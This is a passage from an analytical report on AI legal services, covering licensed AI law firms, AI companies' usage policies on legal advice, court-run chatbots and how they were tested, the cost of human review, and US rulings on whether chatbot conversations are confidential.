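Garfield's first trial win also came in mid-2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, sued a hospitality business for £7,000 in unpaid fees. The business, which had solicitors and a barrister, counterclaimed. Taquidir used Garfield for all the work before the trial, including four witness statements, and paid it about £400, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. A human barrister argued the case at a three-hour hearing. The judge awarded the full amount and dismissed the counterclaim.

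Young called it the first trial an AI lawyer had won against human opposition. Cook, a partner at a competing law firm, objects that a human argued the case and that ordinary templates could do much of Garfield's paperwork. The first point is clearly right, since the dispute depended on a spoken agreement and therefore on questioning witnesses. The second is less convincing, because a template can't analyze a counterclaim. Taquidir could not afford lawyers to prepare the case, so without Garfield there might have been no trial.

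### The people Garfield's clients sue

Garfield works for creditors. Young argues that defendants benefit too, because they receive properly presented claims. This argument has some merit, since a clear claim is easier to answer and Garfield's checks may stop some bad claims early, including defective debt claims like those in the Los Angeles audit.

But a customer can understand the claim and still not know whether she has a defense. Suppose the decorator left one room unpainted. Garfield gets the facts from the decorator, who may not mention the room. The customer may owe less than £800, but if she doesn't respond in time, he can get a judgment for the full amount. Young says defendants contest only about 2 to 5 percent of claims. The customer generally can't complain to the Legal Ombudsman about Garfield, because she isn't its client.

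Lower costs will probably also bring more claims. Young says law firms quickly saw that they could use Garfield to pursue more small debts without hiring staff. This helps people whose customers refuse to pay, but it could also help companies that file debt claims in bulk.

The creditor is not always the stronger side, as Taquidir's case shows. Still, a similar service for defendants would be harder to fund, because defendants who win usually receive no money they could use to pay for it. Young has mentioned small claims over landlords' failure to make repairs as a possible next step. That would help some tenants, but only those who sue.

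### Who is conducting the litigation?

*Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* concerned how much of a court case a solicitor may delegate. A law firm sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart over unpaid fees. Peter Middleton, who worked on the case for another firm, signed the particulars of claim without a practicing certificate, the solicitor's annual license (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

In September 2025, the High Court ruled that people without authorization may assist a solicitor but may not conduct litigation, even under supervision. Conducting litigation without authorization is a crime, so the ruling threatened the way many firms work, according to Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment*. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on March 31, 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of the decision, an unauthorized person may now do litigation work on behalf of an authorized one, who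 must keep responsibility for the work and properly direct, manage, supervise and control it.

The case concerned human staff. Before the appeal, Young said that even the stricter ruling did not affect Garfield, because software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. OpenAI makes nearly the same argument in Chicago, but Garfield has a solicitor who accepts responsibility for the work.

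Formal responsibility may not be enough, however. Datoo, who co-chairs a Law Society committee on technology and law, questions whether a lawyer is really conducting the litigation when software picks the next step, writes the document and files it, and the lawyer barely looks. Datoo compares that lawyer to a fuse, which doesn't direct the current but takes the damage when something fails.

This matters for Young's plan to check only a sample. According to Marsh, the Court of Appeal said that some work needs approval in advance while other work needs less control, and left the details to the regulators. Lighter control seems reasonable for routine invoice claims. A solicitor who read one document in 20 would soon find a mistake that the software makes in every claim. But the solicitor would miss about 95 percent of one-off errors, such as a misread invoice, unless the system flagged those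 documents as risky.

The SRA had issued new guidance on supervision by June 2026. According to gexall (2026), on the website *Civil Litigation Brief*, the guidance raises expectations about delegation and quality checks. A warning to solicitors about AI followed in August, Cox (2026) reports in *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*.

### Later firms

LawFairy, another technology-based firm with SRA authorization, covers more than 70 UK immigration and nationality routes. Thomas dates the authorization to February 2026, while *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) dates it to 2025. Thomas also describes the service as delivered entirely through AI, which could mislead because programmed rules determine the legal answer and generative AI only supports the interface.

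An assessment costs £149. LawFairy's first completed consumer case involved a Swiss man whose adviser had prepared his visa application in the wrong category. LawFairy found the right one and referred him to a solicitor, who spotted further problems and got the visa approved in September 2026. The same rules give the same answer every time, which makes the system easier to check than a chatbot. But a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed points out that the rules can miss an exception nobody programmed.

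Conclusive Legal, which opened in November 2026, offers fixed-price litigation and calls itself AI-powered but "human first" (Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026)).

### The regulators and consumer chatbots

The SRA's guidance binds only the firms it regulates, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT. The Legal Services Board has begun to consider what to do about chatbots. Richard Orpin, who became its chief executive in January 2026, said the case for reviewing the list of reserved activities "is growing," but did not announce a review. For now he favors minimum quality standards that companies could choose to adopt. The Board can already accredit voluntary schemes and publish registers of approved providers, but it has never done so.

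Research published by the Legal Services Board (2026) examined 234 documents from 70 organizations in eight jurisdictions and found almost no standards written for consumer legal AI. Of the standards it did find, most were written for other purposes and 58 percent were non-binding. They were weakest on identifying vulnerable users, directing people to specialist help and giving them a way to complain.

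The public seems to want more than Orpin proposes. In the Board's survey of 1,000 adults, 57 percent preferred mandatory regulation to voluntary standards alone. A voluntary scheme could help a small, careful company show that its tool is better than others. But OpenAI has little reason to submit ChatGPT to an English legal test, since people already use it without one.

The Board has also joined the government's AI Growth Lab, where companies can test legal products under supervision before releasing them. The lab may help makers of new tools, but the most popular chatbots are already on the market. Better evidence would also help, as Sargeant found no UK study of what happened to people who handled their legal problems with AI advice.

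### What the license adds

| | ChatGPT in most US states | ChatGPT in England | Garfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it tell a user what to do? | Unsettled | Yes | Yes, on small debts |
| May it file the case for the user? | No | No | Yes, with approval |
| Did a legal regulator check it first? | No | No | Yes |
| Is a named lawyer responsible? | No | No | Yes |
| Must there be insurance for legal mistakes? | No | No | Yes |

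The English and US systems have much the same effect on people who use general-purpose chatbots. The difference matters more to small companies. Contend can operate openly in England, while US licensing rules have deterred small providers such as ODR.com.

England's open rule also gives companies a reason to stay unlicensed. Most of Garfield's disputes end before a court claim, so a rival could sell the same letters Garfield sells for £7.50 without a solicitor, insurance or eight months of questions from the SRA. The rival could charge less or keep more profit, but its customers could not take complaints to the Ombudsman or rely on the insurance, and many might not notice until something went wrong.

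So far, licensing covers very few of the people who get legal help from AI. Garfield had handled some 600 claims in its first year or so, all for creditors. In the JUSTICE survey, about one in six people with a recent dispute had asked a chatbot. A requirement to license all legal advice would formally cover chatbots, but the American experience suggests that it would be hard to enforce against them and would mostly burden smaller companies.

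## Supervision built into the service

Few people who ask AI for legal help use a service that a legal regulator has approved, so most depend on whatever checks the provider has built in. The largest AI companies have rules about legal advice, but these mainly restrict customers, and the chatbots still answer legal questions. Courts and legal aid groups run narrower tools on documents they have chosen. These tools are easier to check but leave many questions unanswered. A service could also have a trained person read every answer before the user sees it, but this would cost far more than running the chatbot.

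### What the AI companies' rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as updated on October 29, 2025, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license," including legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The betting platform Kalshi then falsely posted that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice, a post it has since deleted. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that "model behavior remains unchanged," according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson interpreted the change as an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* took a similar view.

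Read literally, the 2025 wording prohibited a tenant from asking ChatGPT what to do about her own eviction. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, seem to allow this. They now prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people advice requiring a license, unless a professional is involved. They also prohibit customers from claiming that the AI holds professional credentials.

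OpenAI separately requires human review when customers automate high-stakes actions, such as legal submissions. An AI agent that filed a tenant's answer without human review would break this rule. But OpenAI doesn't require the reviewer to be a lawyer, so the tenant's own approval might be enough.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's policy treats three legal uses of AI as high-risk: advising people on their legal rights, telling them what to do in a specific case, and preparing documents for them to sign or file. A qualified person must review the advice before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and must have the authority to change it. That person needs a license if the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The user must also be told that AI helped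 produce the advice.

Anthropic exempts general legal information from review, along with explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given. The person in the British survey who wanted a lawyer's email explained in plain language would therefore not need a reviewer. Anthropic also exempts applying a fixed rule if this involves no judgment about the individual, which could cover a simple deadline calculation.

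The review requirement applies less clearly to a tenant who asks Claude about her own case. She is a user, and the answer is legal advice, but she can't have a lawyer review it before she sees it. The requirement makes practical sense only for a business or adviser who passes Claude's answers on to other people. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* similarly limited the safeguards to consumer-facing uses and exempted dealings between businesses.

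Google has the loosest rules of the three. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as law and housing, and prohibits deceptive claims of legal expertise. It has no specific rule against giving legal advice. One version of the terms for Google's AI services tells users not to rely on the services for legal advice.

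All three companies' models give individual advice anyway. In the Czech custody study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended how two particular parents should divide time with their children. When laypeople left key facts out of their descriptions of real disputes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 usually answered without pointing out the omission. Researchers tested the models rather than the consumer apps, which may add warnings, but no lawyer reads ChatGPT's answer before the user does.

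Small companies that build on these models must follow rules that don't apply to the model makers' own chatbots. Courtroom5's free app inside ChatGPT offers "plain-English litigation guidance" in all 50 states, according to Ebron. Under OpenAI's policy, the app must involve a licensed professional if it gives tailored guidance that requires a license. But licensing rules vary by place, and OpenAI's condition would restrict very little in Alaska or England.

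### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Court System released a chatbot called the Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. AVA answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The court wanted a cheap version of its family law helpline, where court employees explain procedures for free. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the court expected the project to take three months, but development took well over a year.

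AVA was supposed to answer only from the court's documents. During testing, when someone asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has no law schools. The team had trouble with made-up answers like this with every model it used. Tom Martin, whose company LawDroid built AVA, worked extensively to limit its answers to what was on the court's probate pages.

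Early versions also expressed too much sympathy. Test users said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the team removed the condolences.

To check AVA's accuracy, staff wrote 91 questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car to the user. They recorded and assessed each answer, and LawDroid made corrections. Having people read every answer took too long, so the court cut the list to 16 questions, according to NBC News, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage. The shorter list mixed questions AVA had gotten wrong with complicated ones and basic ones that users would probably ask often.

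A list this short can show whether an update has brought back an old mistake, but it can't establish that errors are rare. Even if AVA answered 16 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 17 percent (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). If it answered 91 correctly, the limit would be about 3 percent. The court could run the short list often and a larger random sample occasionally. It will need to keep testing because OpenAI and other developers retire old models, and the replacements may behave differently.

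The court also lowered its goals. Stacey Marz, its administrative director, had wanted AVA to do what a human helper does, but concluded the answers were not accurate or complete enough. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the public version explains procedures and identifies forms. It can't tell people what to do in their case, review a document or discuss any other area of law. Every answer links to the court pages it is based on, and the court tells users to check them.

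Marz said the chatbot needed to be "100% accurate" because a grieving family could act on a wrong answer. Her caution is understandable, but few human helpers could meet that standard, and people probably used general-purpose chatbots while they waited. A fairer standard is whether AVA gives fewer harmful answers than the free chatbots people would otherwise use. No such comparison seems to be public.

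### How other courts and legal aid groups check their tools

Nevada has better data on real use. Its court administration runs a chatbot for family law and probate. Duke University researchers and students rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale for *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026). Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that about 46 percent were "helpful and actionable," meaning correct with a useful next step, and 1 percent were harmful. The other 53 percent fell in between.

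One percent is encouraging, but it comes to about 15 sessions, and some of these users may have been dealing with domestic violence or custody of a child. The auditors recommended that the chatbot get better at recognizing dangerous situations and suggest calling 911 or child protective services. The true rate could also be higher, because someone reading a conversation can't see facts the user left out.

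Keith Porcaro, who led the audit, said it remains unclear how much harm is acceptable in exchange for helping more people. Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University raised the same question about vulnerable users. According to Markovich, she also pointed out that organizations have a duty of care, which makes it especially serious to leave known mistakes uncorrected.

Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, was 70 percent accurate in testing with GPT-3.5, 90 percent with GPT-4, and 99 percent after the team adjusted retrieval, filtered the answers and added legal oversight. The mistakes the team found included the false claim that private car sales are always final. The team made the last three changes more or less together, so the figures don't show how much of the final nine-point gain came from legal oversight.

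A court can also leave fewer decisions to the language model. The nonprofit Free Law Project is building a Litigant Portal with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users can follow a path of buttons or ask an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided content. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes sessions in which court experts tested the decision trees on realistic cases and revised them immediately. A user who follows the buttons can't easily skip a question that determines which form they need, whereas a chatbot may never ask it.

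### Tools and trials in Los Angeles

Stanford researchers are piloting three tools with the Los Angeles Superior Court, each for a different stage of a case. Stanford says they have funding for up to three years.

The Default Assistant helps court staff find legal errors in a creditor's or landlord's papers before the court enters a default judgment. It could protect people who never respond to the lawsuit and so would not benefit from a chatbot. The earlier audit of debt cases in the same court suggests that such errors exist. The tool will help only if staff have time to investigate what it flags and judges refuse faulty requests for default judgment.

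Referral Routing collects details about people's situations and directs them to suitable legal help, with instructions for getting it. For the Los Angeles tenant from the earlier sections, it could collect her address, household income and the date she got the court papers, then send her to the city's free lawyers. But she would have to find the tool first, and the court's own websites rarely appear in Google results.

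The third tool is an AI-enabled platform for settling disputes online, which the researchers are designing with the American Arbitration Association and ODR.com. Settling quickly could spare a tenant a trial and a judgment against her. It could also lead her to sign a bad deal, because the landlord will usually have a lawyer and she usually won't. To evaluate the platform properly, the researchers would need to look at the terms of the settlements as well as how many people settle.

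*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) describes a separate randomized trial of redesigned court notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court papers. The registered plan covers 20,000 eviction cases in ten groups of 2,000. The last digit of the case number determines which of five notices a tenant gets and whether the tenant also gets reminders. Clerks assign the numbers in order as cases arrive, so neither the landlord nor the researchers can choose which notice a tenant gets.

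About 40 percent of tenants file an answer under the current notice. The trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of 1.9 percentage points from the reminders, or 3.1 points from the redesign. At 2023 filing levels, an increase of 1.9 points would mean about 900 more tenants answering each year. The researchers will also count default judgments, dismissals and orders to remove tenants, and they hope to track credit scores and later moves.

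The notices were due to go out between April and September 2026, and the study runs until the end of 2027. Unlike most studies of legal chatbots, it measures what happens in court, but it doesn't test AI advice. If text messages raise the answer rate as much as anyone could hope a chatbot would, courts should probably pay for the text messages first.

### When a person checks the answer

Human review can protect the person who asked only if the reviewer reads the answer before it is sent, as Garfield.Law's solicitors did with its early documents. Alaska's staff reviewed test answers before the release, and Duke's auditors read Nevada's conversations after they took place. Both of these reviews can help future users.

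Another approach is to give the AI to a trained adviser, who decides what to tell the client. The best trial of this approach was in public benefits rather than law. Nava, a company that builds government services, made a chatbot for caseworkers who help people apply for programs such as Medicaid and food assistance. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a randomized trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions based on real experiences. Seeing the chatbot's responses raised their accuracy by an estimated 40 percent on average, and by more on difficult questions.

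The trial gave caseworkers the chatbot's responses, so it didn't test whether they would think to consult it. A 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County suggests that many would not consult it often. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use fell over time. The responses were easier to read than the official manuals but still required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade.

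Legal advisers could plausibly gain too, since rules about benefits resemble many legal rules. But eligibility for benefits often depends on a fairly standard set of facts, such as income and household size, while an eviction defense may depend on a conversation with the landlord that the tenant hasn't mentioned.

One group working on AI policy for courts chose to train clerks, librarians and self-help staff instead of telling litigants how to use AI. According to Thomson Reuters Institute's *When Courts Meet GenAI* (2026), it was hard to give the public examples without seeming to endorse a product. These workers already talk to litigants, but training them does not help people who ask a chatbot and never visit the courthouse.

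### What full review would cost

If a service handles 10,000 conversations a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 833 hours a day. If each reviewer reads for six hours of an eight-hour shift, the service needs 139 reviewers on duty every day. To cover seven days a week with people who work five, it has to employ 195, before allowing for vacations or illness.

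At $50 per paid hour, an assumed figure for a trained paralegal, the results depend mostly on the reading time:

| Minutes per conversation | Reviewers on duty | Reviewers employed | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 78 | $2.22 |
| 5 | 139 | 195 | $5.56 |
| 15 | 417 | 584 | $16.67 |

By comparison, 20 questions to AVA cost about 11 cents under one setup, so a five-question conversation costs less than 3 cents. Five minutes of human review would cost about 200 times as much. Two minutes is hardly enough to look up a local rule, and 15 minutes may not be enough to check several citations.

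A service could instead review only the conversations that look risky. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 conversations contain a harmful answer, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the harmful answers they see. Reviewing every conversation would correct 80. If software flagged 500 conversations, including 60 of the harmful ones, reviewers would correct 48, and the service would need about 10 employees instead of 195. A random sample of the same size would contain only about five harmful answers. Reading some random conversations would still be worthwhile, because it would show what the software misses.

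The 80 percent is a guess, and the real figure could be much lower. At a 1 percent error rate, a reviewer who reads 72 conversations a day sees less than one harmful answer a day on average, and it is hard to keep reading closely when almost every answer is fine. Reviewers also start from a fluent answer that looks complete, and agreeing with it is easier than working out the law themselves.

Missing facts are even harder to catch. If a chatbot tells a tenant to answer by July 27, the reviewer can check the arithmetic but can't know that her papers had spent two weeks with a roommate without writing back to ask her.

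A service could test its reviewers by secretly adding answers with known mistakes to the ones they review and counting how many mistakes they catch. This would be cheap and would provide more useful information than a promise that a human reviews the answers.

### Which safeguards catch which errors

Restricting a tool to one subject and a set of approved documents reduces the risk that it will answer from the wrong law, but AVA invented a law school despite such a restriction. The approved documents can also be wrong. According to Thomson Reuters, EVA, an assistant for court staff, gave inaccurate answers because its source material contained outdated procedures, and experts had to review them. An eviction tool that relied on a page with California's old five-day deadline would repeat the mistake whenever the deadline came up and link to the page as support.

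Missing facts are probably the most common serious problem for laypeople, and there is experimental evidence that asking for them helps. In the *LexPilot* tests, relevant questions improved Claude Opus 5's predictions and irrelevant ones made them worse, so a tool needs to ask the right questions. For common problems such as evictions, lawyers can write these questions in advance.

A tool should also find out where the user lives before it states a rule. The Los Angeles tenant's defense depends on a city rule, and in a city without that rule, she could lose her case by following the same advice. Court-run tools partly avoid the problem by covering only one state or court. No trial seems to have measured how much a location question helps in a general-purpose chatbot, but answering one takes only a few seconds.

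Software can look up citations and block most invented cases, but this check rarely catches real cases that don't support the point they're cited for. To help users spot such errors, Nava PBC's chatbot shows the exact passage behind each answer and links to the original document. A caseworker can use the passage to catch a bad summary, but a layperson may find that harder, particularly when the passage comes from a court opinion.

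Deadline warnings are for people who ask about their rights but don't think to ask how long they have to respond. Ordinary software can count ten court days on a calendar, so the language model only has to get the right starting date and method of delivery from the user. The Los Angeles trial should provide the first strong evidence on whether reminders lead more tenants to respond, though it won't show whether tenants trust a deadline from a chatbot.

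Some people, such as a parent who mentions violence or a tenant with two days left to answer, need a human. LIA, the chatbot on Legal Aid of North Carolina's website, links users to legal clinics and other services, according to the organization's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025). A link is a weak handover if nobody answers the phone or the legal aid office can't take another case. A stronger one would book an appointment and, with the user's permission, pass on the facts so the user doesn't have to repeat them.

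A provider cannot improve these safeguards much unless it keeps records of what went wrong. Duke's auditors could assess LIA because they had data from its first six months of use, and Legal Aid of North Carolina let them publish the results. The Alaska court keeps transcripts and says it may have outsiders audit them. An audit also needs strict limits on who can read the transcripts, because people disclose sensitive information even when a tool asks them not to.

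Outside reports are a poor substitute for supervision within the service. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* lets anyone report a chatbot that gave wrong information about legal rights or invented a hotline, but these reports, like Utah's complaint data, miss mistakes that users don't notice. Someone reading the provider's transcripts could spot that a tenant was given the wrong deadline even if she didn't, and might still reach her in time if the provider had a way to contact her.

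## Confidentiality of conversations with a chatbot

A person who tells a lawyer something damaging can usually keep the other side from learning what was said. Under current US rulings, attorney-client privilege does not cover the same conversation with a chatbot, because a chatbot is not a lawyer. In 2026, however, several courts let self-represented litigants withhold their AI conversations under a separate rule that protects preparation for a lawsuit. All of these rulings came from trial courts, so other judges can disagree.

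### Privilege and work product

Privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. It belongs to the client, who can lose it by sharing the conversation with almost anyone else.

Work product is material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on which defense to raise. In federal civil cases, both lawyers and parties can claim protection from having to disclose it. The other side can overcome this protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. A party generally gives up the protection only by showing the material to an opponent or by making it much more likely that an opponent will get it.

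Neither rule protects the underlying facts from disclosure. If a tenant tells a chatbot that she never reported a broken heater, and the landlord's lawyer later asks her under oath whether she reported it, she has to answer truthfully.

### How a conversation gets out

AI companies store conversations, and under a consumer tool's default settings they may also review them or use them for training, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). An opponent in a legal dispute, such as a landlord, doesn't automatically see stored chats but can demand them by asking the user for copies or sending the company a subpoena, a legal order to produce records. Prosecutors can do the same in criminal cases. Inner City Press (2026) describes a defense lawyer's attempt in June to block a government subpoena to OpenAI. Police can also find saved chats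 when they search someone's devices.

### Heppner and Warner

On February 10, 2026, two federal judges ruled on whether AI conversations were protected, and they reached opposite results.

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, already had lawyers when he used Claude to outline possible defenses. He later shared the results with his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude. When FBI agents arrested him, they seized about 31 documents that recorded the conversations.

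In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read the defendant's conversations with Claude. Attorney-client privilege did not protect them because Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had sought legal advice, but decided that Heppner had not, partly because Claude told prosecutors it couldn't give formal legal advice. That reason is weak, because chatbots often give legal advice along with a disclaimer.

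The documents were not work product either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff suggested that privilege might have applied if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, which would then have worked somewhat like a lawyer's assistant. He also held that Heppner gave up the privilege in anything from his lawyers that he typed into Claude.

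Sohyon Warner represented herself in an employment lawsuit against Gilbarco, which demanded all documents and information about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) denied the request because it came after the deadline and the information was irrelevant or, at best, not worth the burden of producing it. Patti ruled that even if Gilbarco had been entitled to ask, the material was Warner's protected work product. She had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs "are tools, not persons," and she had not shown the material to an opponent. Patti also protected Gilbarco's preparation by refusing to give Warner two internal investigation reports.

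The missed deadline was enough to defeat most of Gilbarco's motion, so another judge could treat what Patti wrote about AI as secondary.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

The results are compatible because Heppner had lawyers and worked apart from them, while Warner was acting as her own lawyer. Bressler, Amery & Ross' *The Warner and Morgan Courts Find a Pro Se Party's Conversations* (2026) calls the rulings "easily harmonized." But Illinois Lawyer Now's *Work Product Privilege and AI* (2026) doubts that this difference is enough to reconcile them, given the language in the two decisions.

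In *Heppner*, Rakoff denied work product protection because no lawyer had directed the work. He considered the sharing of material with an AI tool only when he discussed privilege. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) and the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* overstate the conflict by describing *Heppner* as a ruling that such sharing gives up work product protection.

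Still, the judges seem to disagree about what the protection is for. Rakoff wrote that it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and he rejected an earlier ruling in a civil case, *Shih v. Petal Card*, that had protected material a plaintiff prepared without a lawyer's direction. A judge who applied this reasoning strictly could deny protection to self-represented people because they have no lawyer.

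### Colorado, Texas and New York

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave the fullest answer to that argument. Archie Morgan was representing himself in a Colorado discrimination suit against V2X, a former employer. The judge pointed out that the federal work-product rule protects material prepared by any party, and that a 1970 amendment was meant to extend it beyond lawyers. A self-represented person is both party and advocate, so Morgan's case did not have the gap that existed between Heppner and his lawyers. The judge also noted that *Heppner* was a criminal case, to which the civil rule does not apply.

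Dominguez Braswell compared chatbots to email. Google can access Gmail messages, but people who use Gmail don't give up all their privacy. Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential documents, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy.

In June 2026, a Texas Business Court judge went further in *Tate Group v. Legacy*, protecting the ChatGPT conversations of someone who ran a company, even though the company had lawyers. The judge relied on Texas's own rule, which covers material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. But the company had to disclose the discovery materials (documents exchanged in the case) that it had put into ChatGPT.

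The next day, in *Assini v Hayward*, a New York state judge canceled a subpoena to OpenAI for the chats of John Recchio, who was representing himself in a business dispute (Fischer, 2026). His opponents had sought the prompts, uploads and answers behind his filings, and any chats that mentioned them or the case. The judge found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive, but warned Recchio to follow the court's rules on AI. The ruling is useful to tenants and debtors because most of their cases are in state courts.

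England may already protect conversations with a chatbot more broadly, because litigation privilege there does not depend on a lawyer's direction. Mondaq's *US Courts Find Privilege Applies to Use of Public AI Tools* discusses this contrast with *Heppner*.

### The other side's confidential documents

The work product doctrine protects a litigant's own preparation, but it does not permit the litigant to put an opponent's confidential documents into a chatbot. Courts often issue a protective order that limits what each side may do with such documents.

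In *Morgan*, the new order bars both sides from entering confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prevents it from training on the information or disclosing it unnecessarily, and allows the user to delete it. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that this excludes most, if not all, free and cheap tools, and that suitable business accounts may cost more than a self-represented person can afford. Morgan could still use AI for work that didn't involve confidential information. The judge also cautioned both sides against marking too much as confidential. Otherwise a company could stop a self-represented opponent from using AI on the main evidence by labeling that evidence confidential.

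A December 2026 ruling in Kansas extended such limits to AI agents, which can work with files on a user's own computer. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark suit by Airbnb, had given OpenAI's Codex access to a folder containing the company's confidential files. He said he had never uploaded them because they stayed on his hard drive. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland treated the access as submitting the files to AI (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The protective order had required Tillman to certify certain safeguards before submitting confidential files to AI, including his ability to delete them from the tool.

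Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal expenses, but refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case. Tillman had told Airbnb that he could delete his own copies but could not vouch for the provider's storage and backups, which few ordinary users could do.

### What a landlord could demand

Suppose the landlord of the Los Angeles tenant who owes $1,500 asks for every ChatGPT conversation she has had about the apartment. If the judge follows the rulings in *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini*, the results would probably look like this:

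| What the landlord wants | Can the tenant refuse? |
|---|---|
| The date she reported the broken heater | No, this is a fact |
| Chats about her defenses after she got the court papers | Probably |
| A chat about the heater months before any dispute | Probably not, because she wasn't preparing for a lawsuit |
| A chat that mixes her defense with messages about a new job | She can probably withhold the part about her defense, and object that the rest is irrelevant |

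She can argue that she wrote the messages to prepare her case, that OpenAI is not her opponent, and that the landlord can ask her about the facts directly. If the judge won't reject the whole demand, she can ask the judge to limit it to specific messages, as Recchio did. The rulings from other states may persuade a California judge but don't bind one.

AI material that the tenant presents as evidence would be harder to protect. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling that prompts used to select documents for an expert witness were part of the basis for the expert's opinion. Similarly, if the tenant relies on a chatbot's calculation of what she owes, the landlord has a better argument for seeing how she got it.

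If a person without a lawyer gets one of the city's free lawyers, what she tells the lawyer would be protected, but what she tells a chatbot could become less protected. Under *Heppner*, her own research with the chatbot might no longer count as work product, and pasting in the lawyer's email could waive the privilege in that advice. She should ask the lawyer before using the chatbot, even if she only wants the email explained in plain language.

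A landlord is unlikely to pay a lawyer to fight over chat logs when the debt is only $1,500. Employers may have more reason to, and both Warner and Morgan were suing over their jobs.

### Warnings to users

More than a dozen major US law firms have warned clients about chatbots, according to The American Bazaar. One of them, Sher Tremonte, stated in a client contract that sharing a lawyer's advice with a chatbot could end attorney-client privilege. People without lawyers don't get these warnings. *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (Soliman, 2026) says that courts and legal services may need to do more to warn them about free AI tools.

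Dominguez Braswell opened the *Morgan* order with a plain-language summary telling Morgan not to put confidential information into standard ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar tools. Other judges could easily do the same. Utah's draft notice for legal software mentions the lack of confidentiality but doesn't list what a tenant should leave out. A more useful notice would list the lawyer's emails, the other side's confidential documents, and personal details that don't affect the answer. It should not tell her to leave out every damaging fact, because the chatbot may need those facts to give correct advice.

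### A new privilege for AI advice

The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a person's conversation with an AI privileged if asking "a human professional" for the same advice would have been privileged. The sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people need to disclose everything, including things they did wrong, to get the best legal or medical advice. A committee approved the bill 6–0, according to News From The States. Kolodin wants courts to work out the details, and the bill leaves many open. It states the privilege in a single sentence, does not define "artificial intelligence," and does not require AI companies to keep anything secret.

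Kolodin's argument fits the evidence that chatbots give worse answers when users leave out facts. But a privilege may not make people much more candid now. Dominguez Braswell cited research showing that people already tell chatbots sensitive things, often without understanding what happens to the information. The fairness argument is stronger, because a landlord can discuss the weak points of a case with a lawyer in private, while a tenant who can't afford a lawyer has no equivalent.

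In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins considers any such privilege premature under current conditions. Rakoff quoted Robbins's point that recognized privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline. The Arizona bill would give users a privilege without imposing any of those duties on the AI company.

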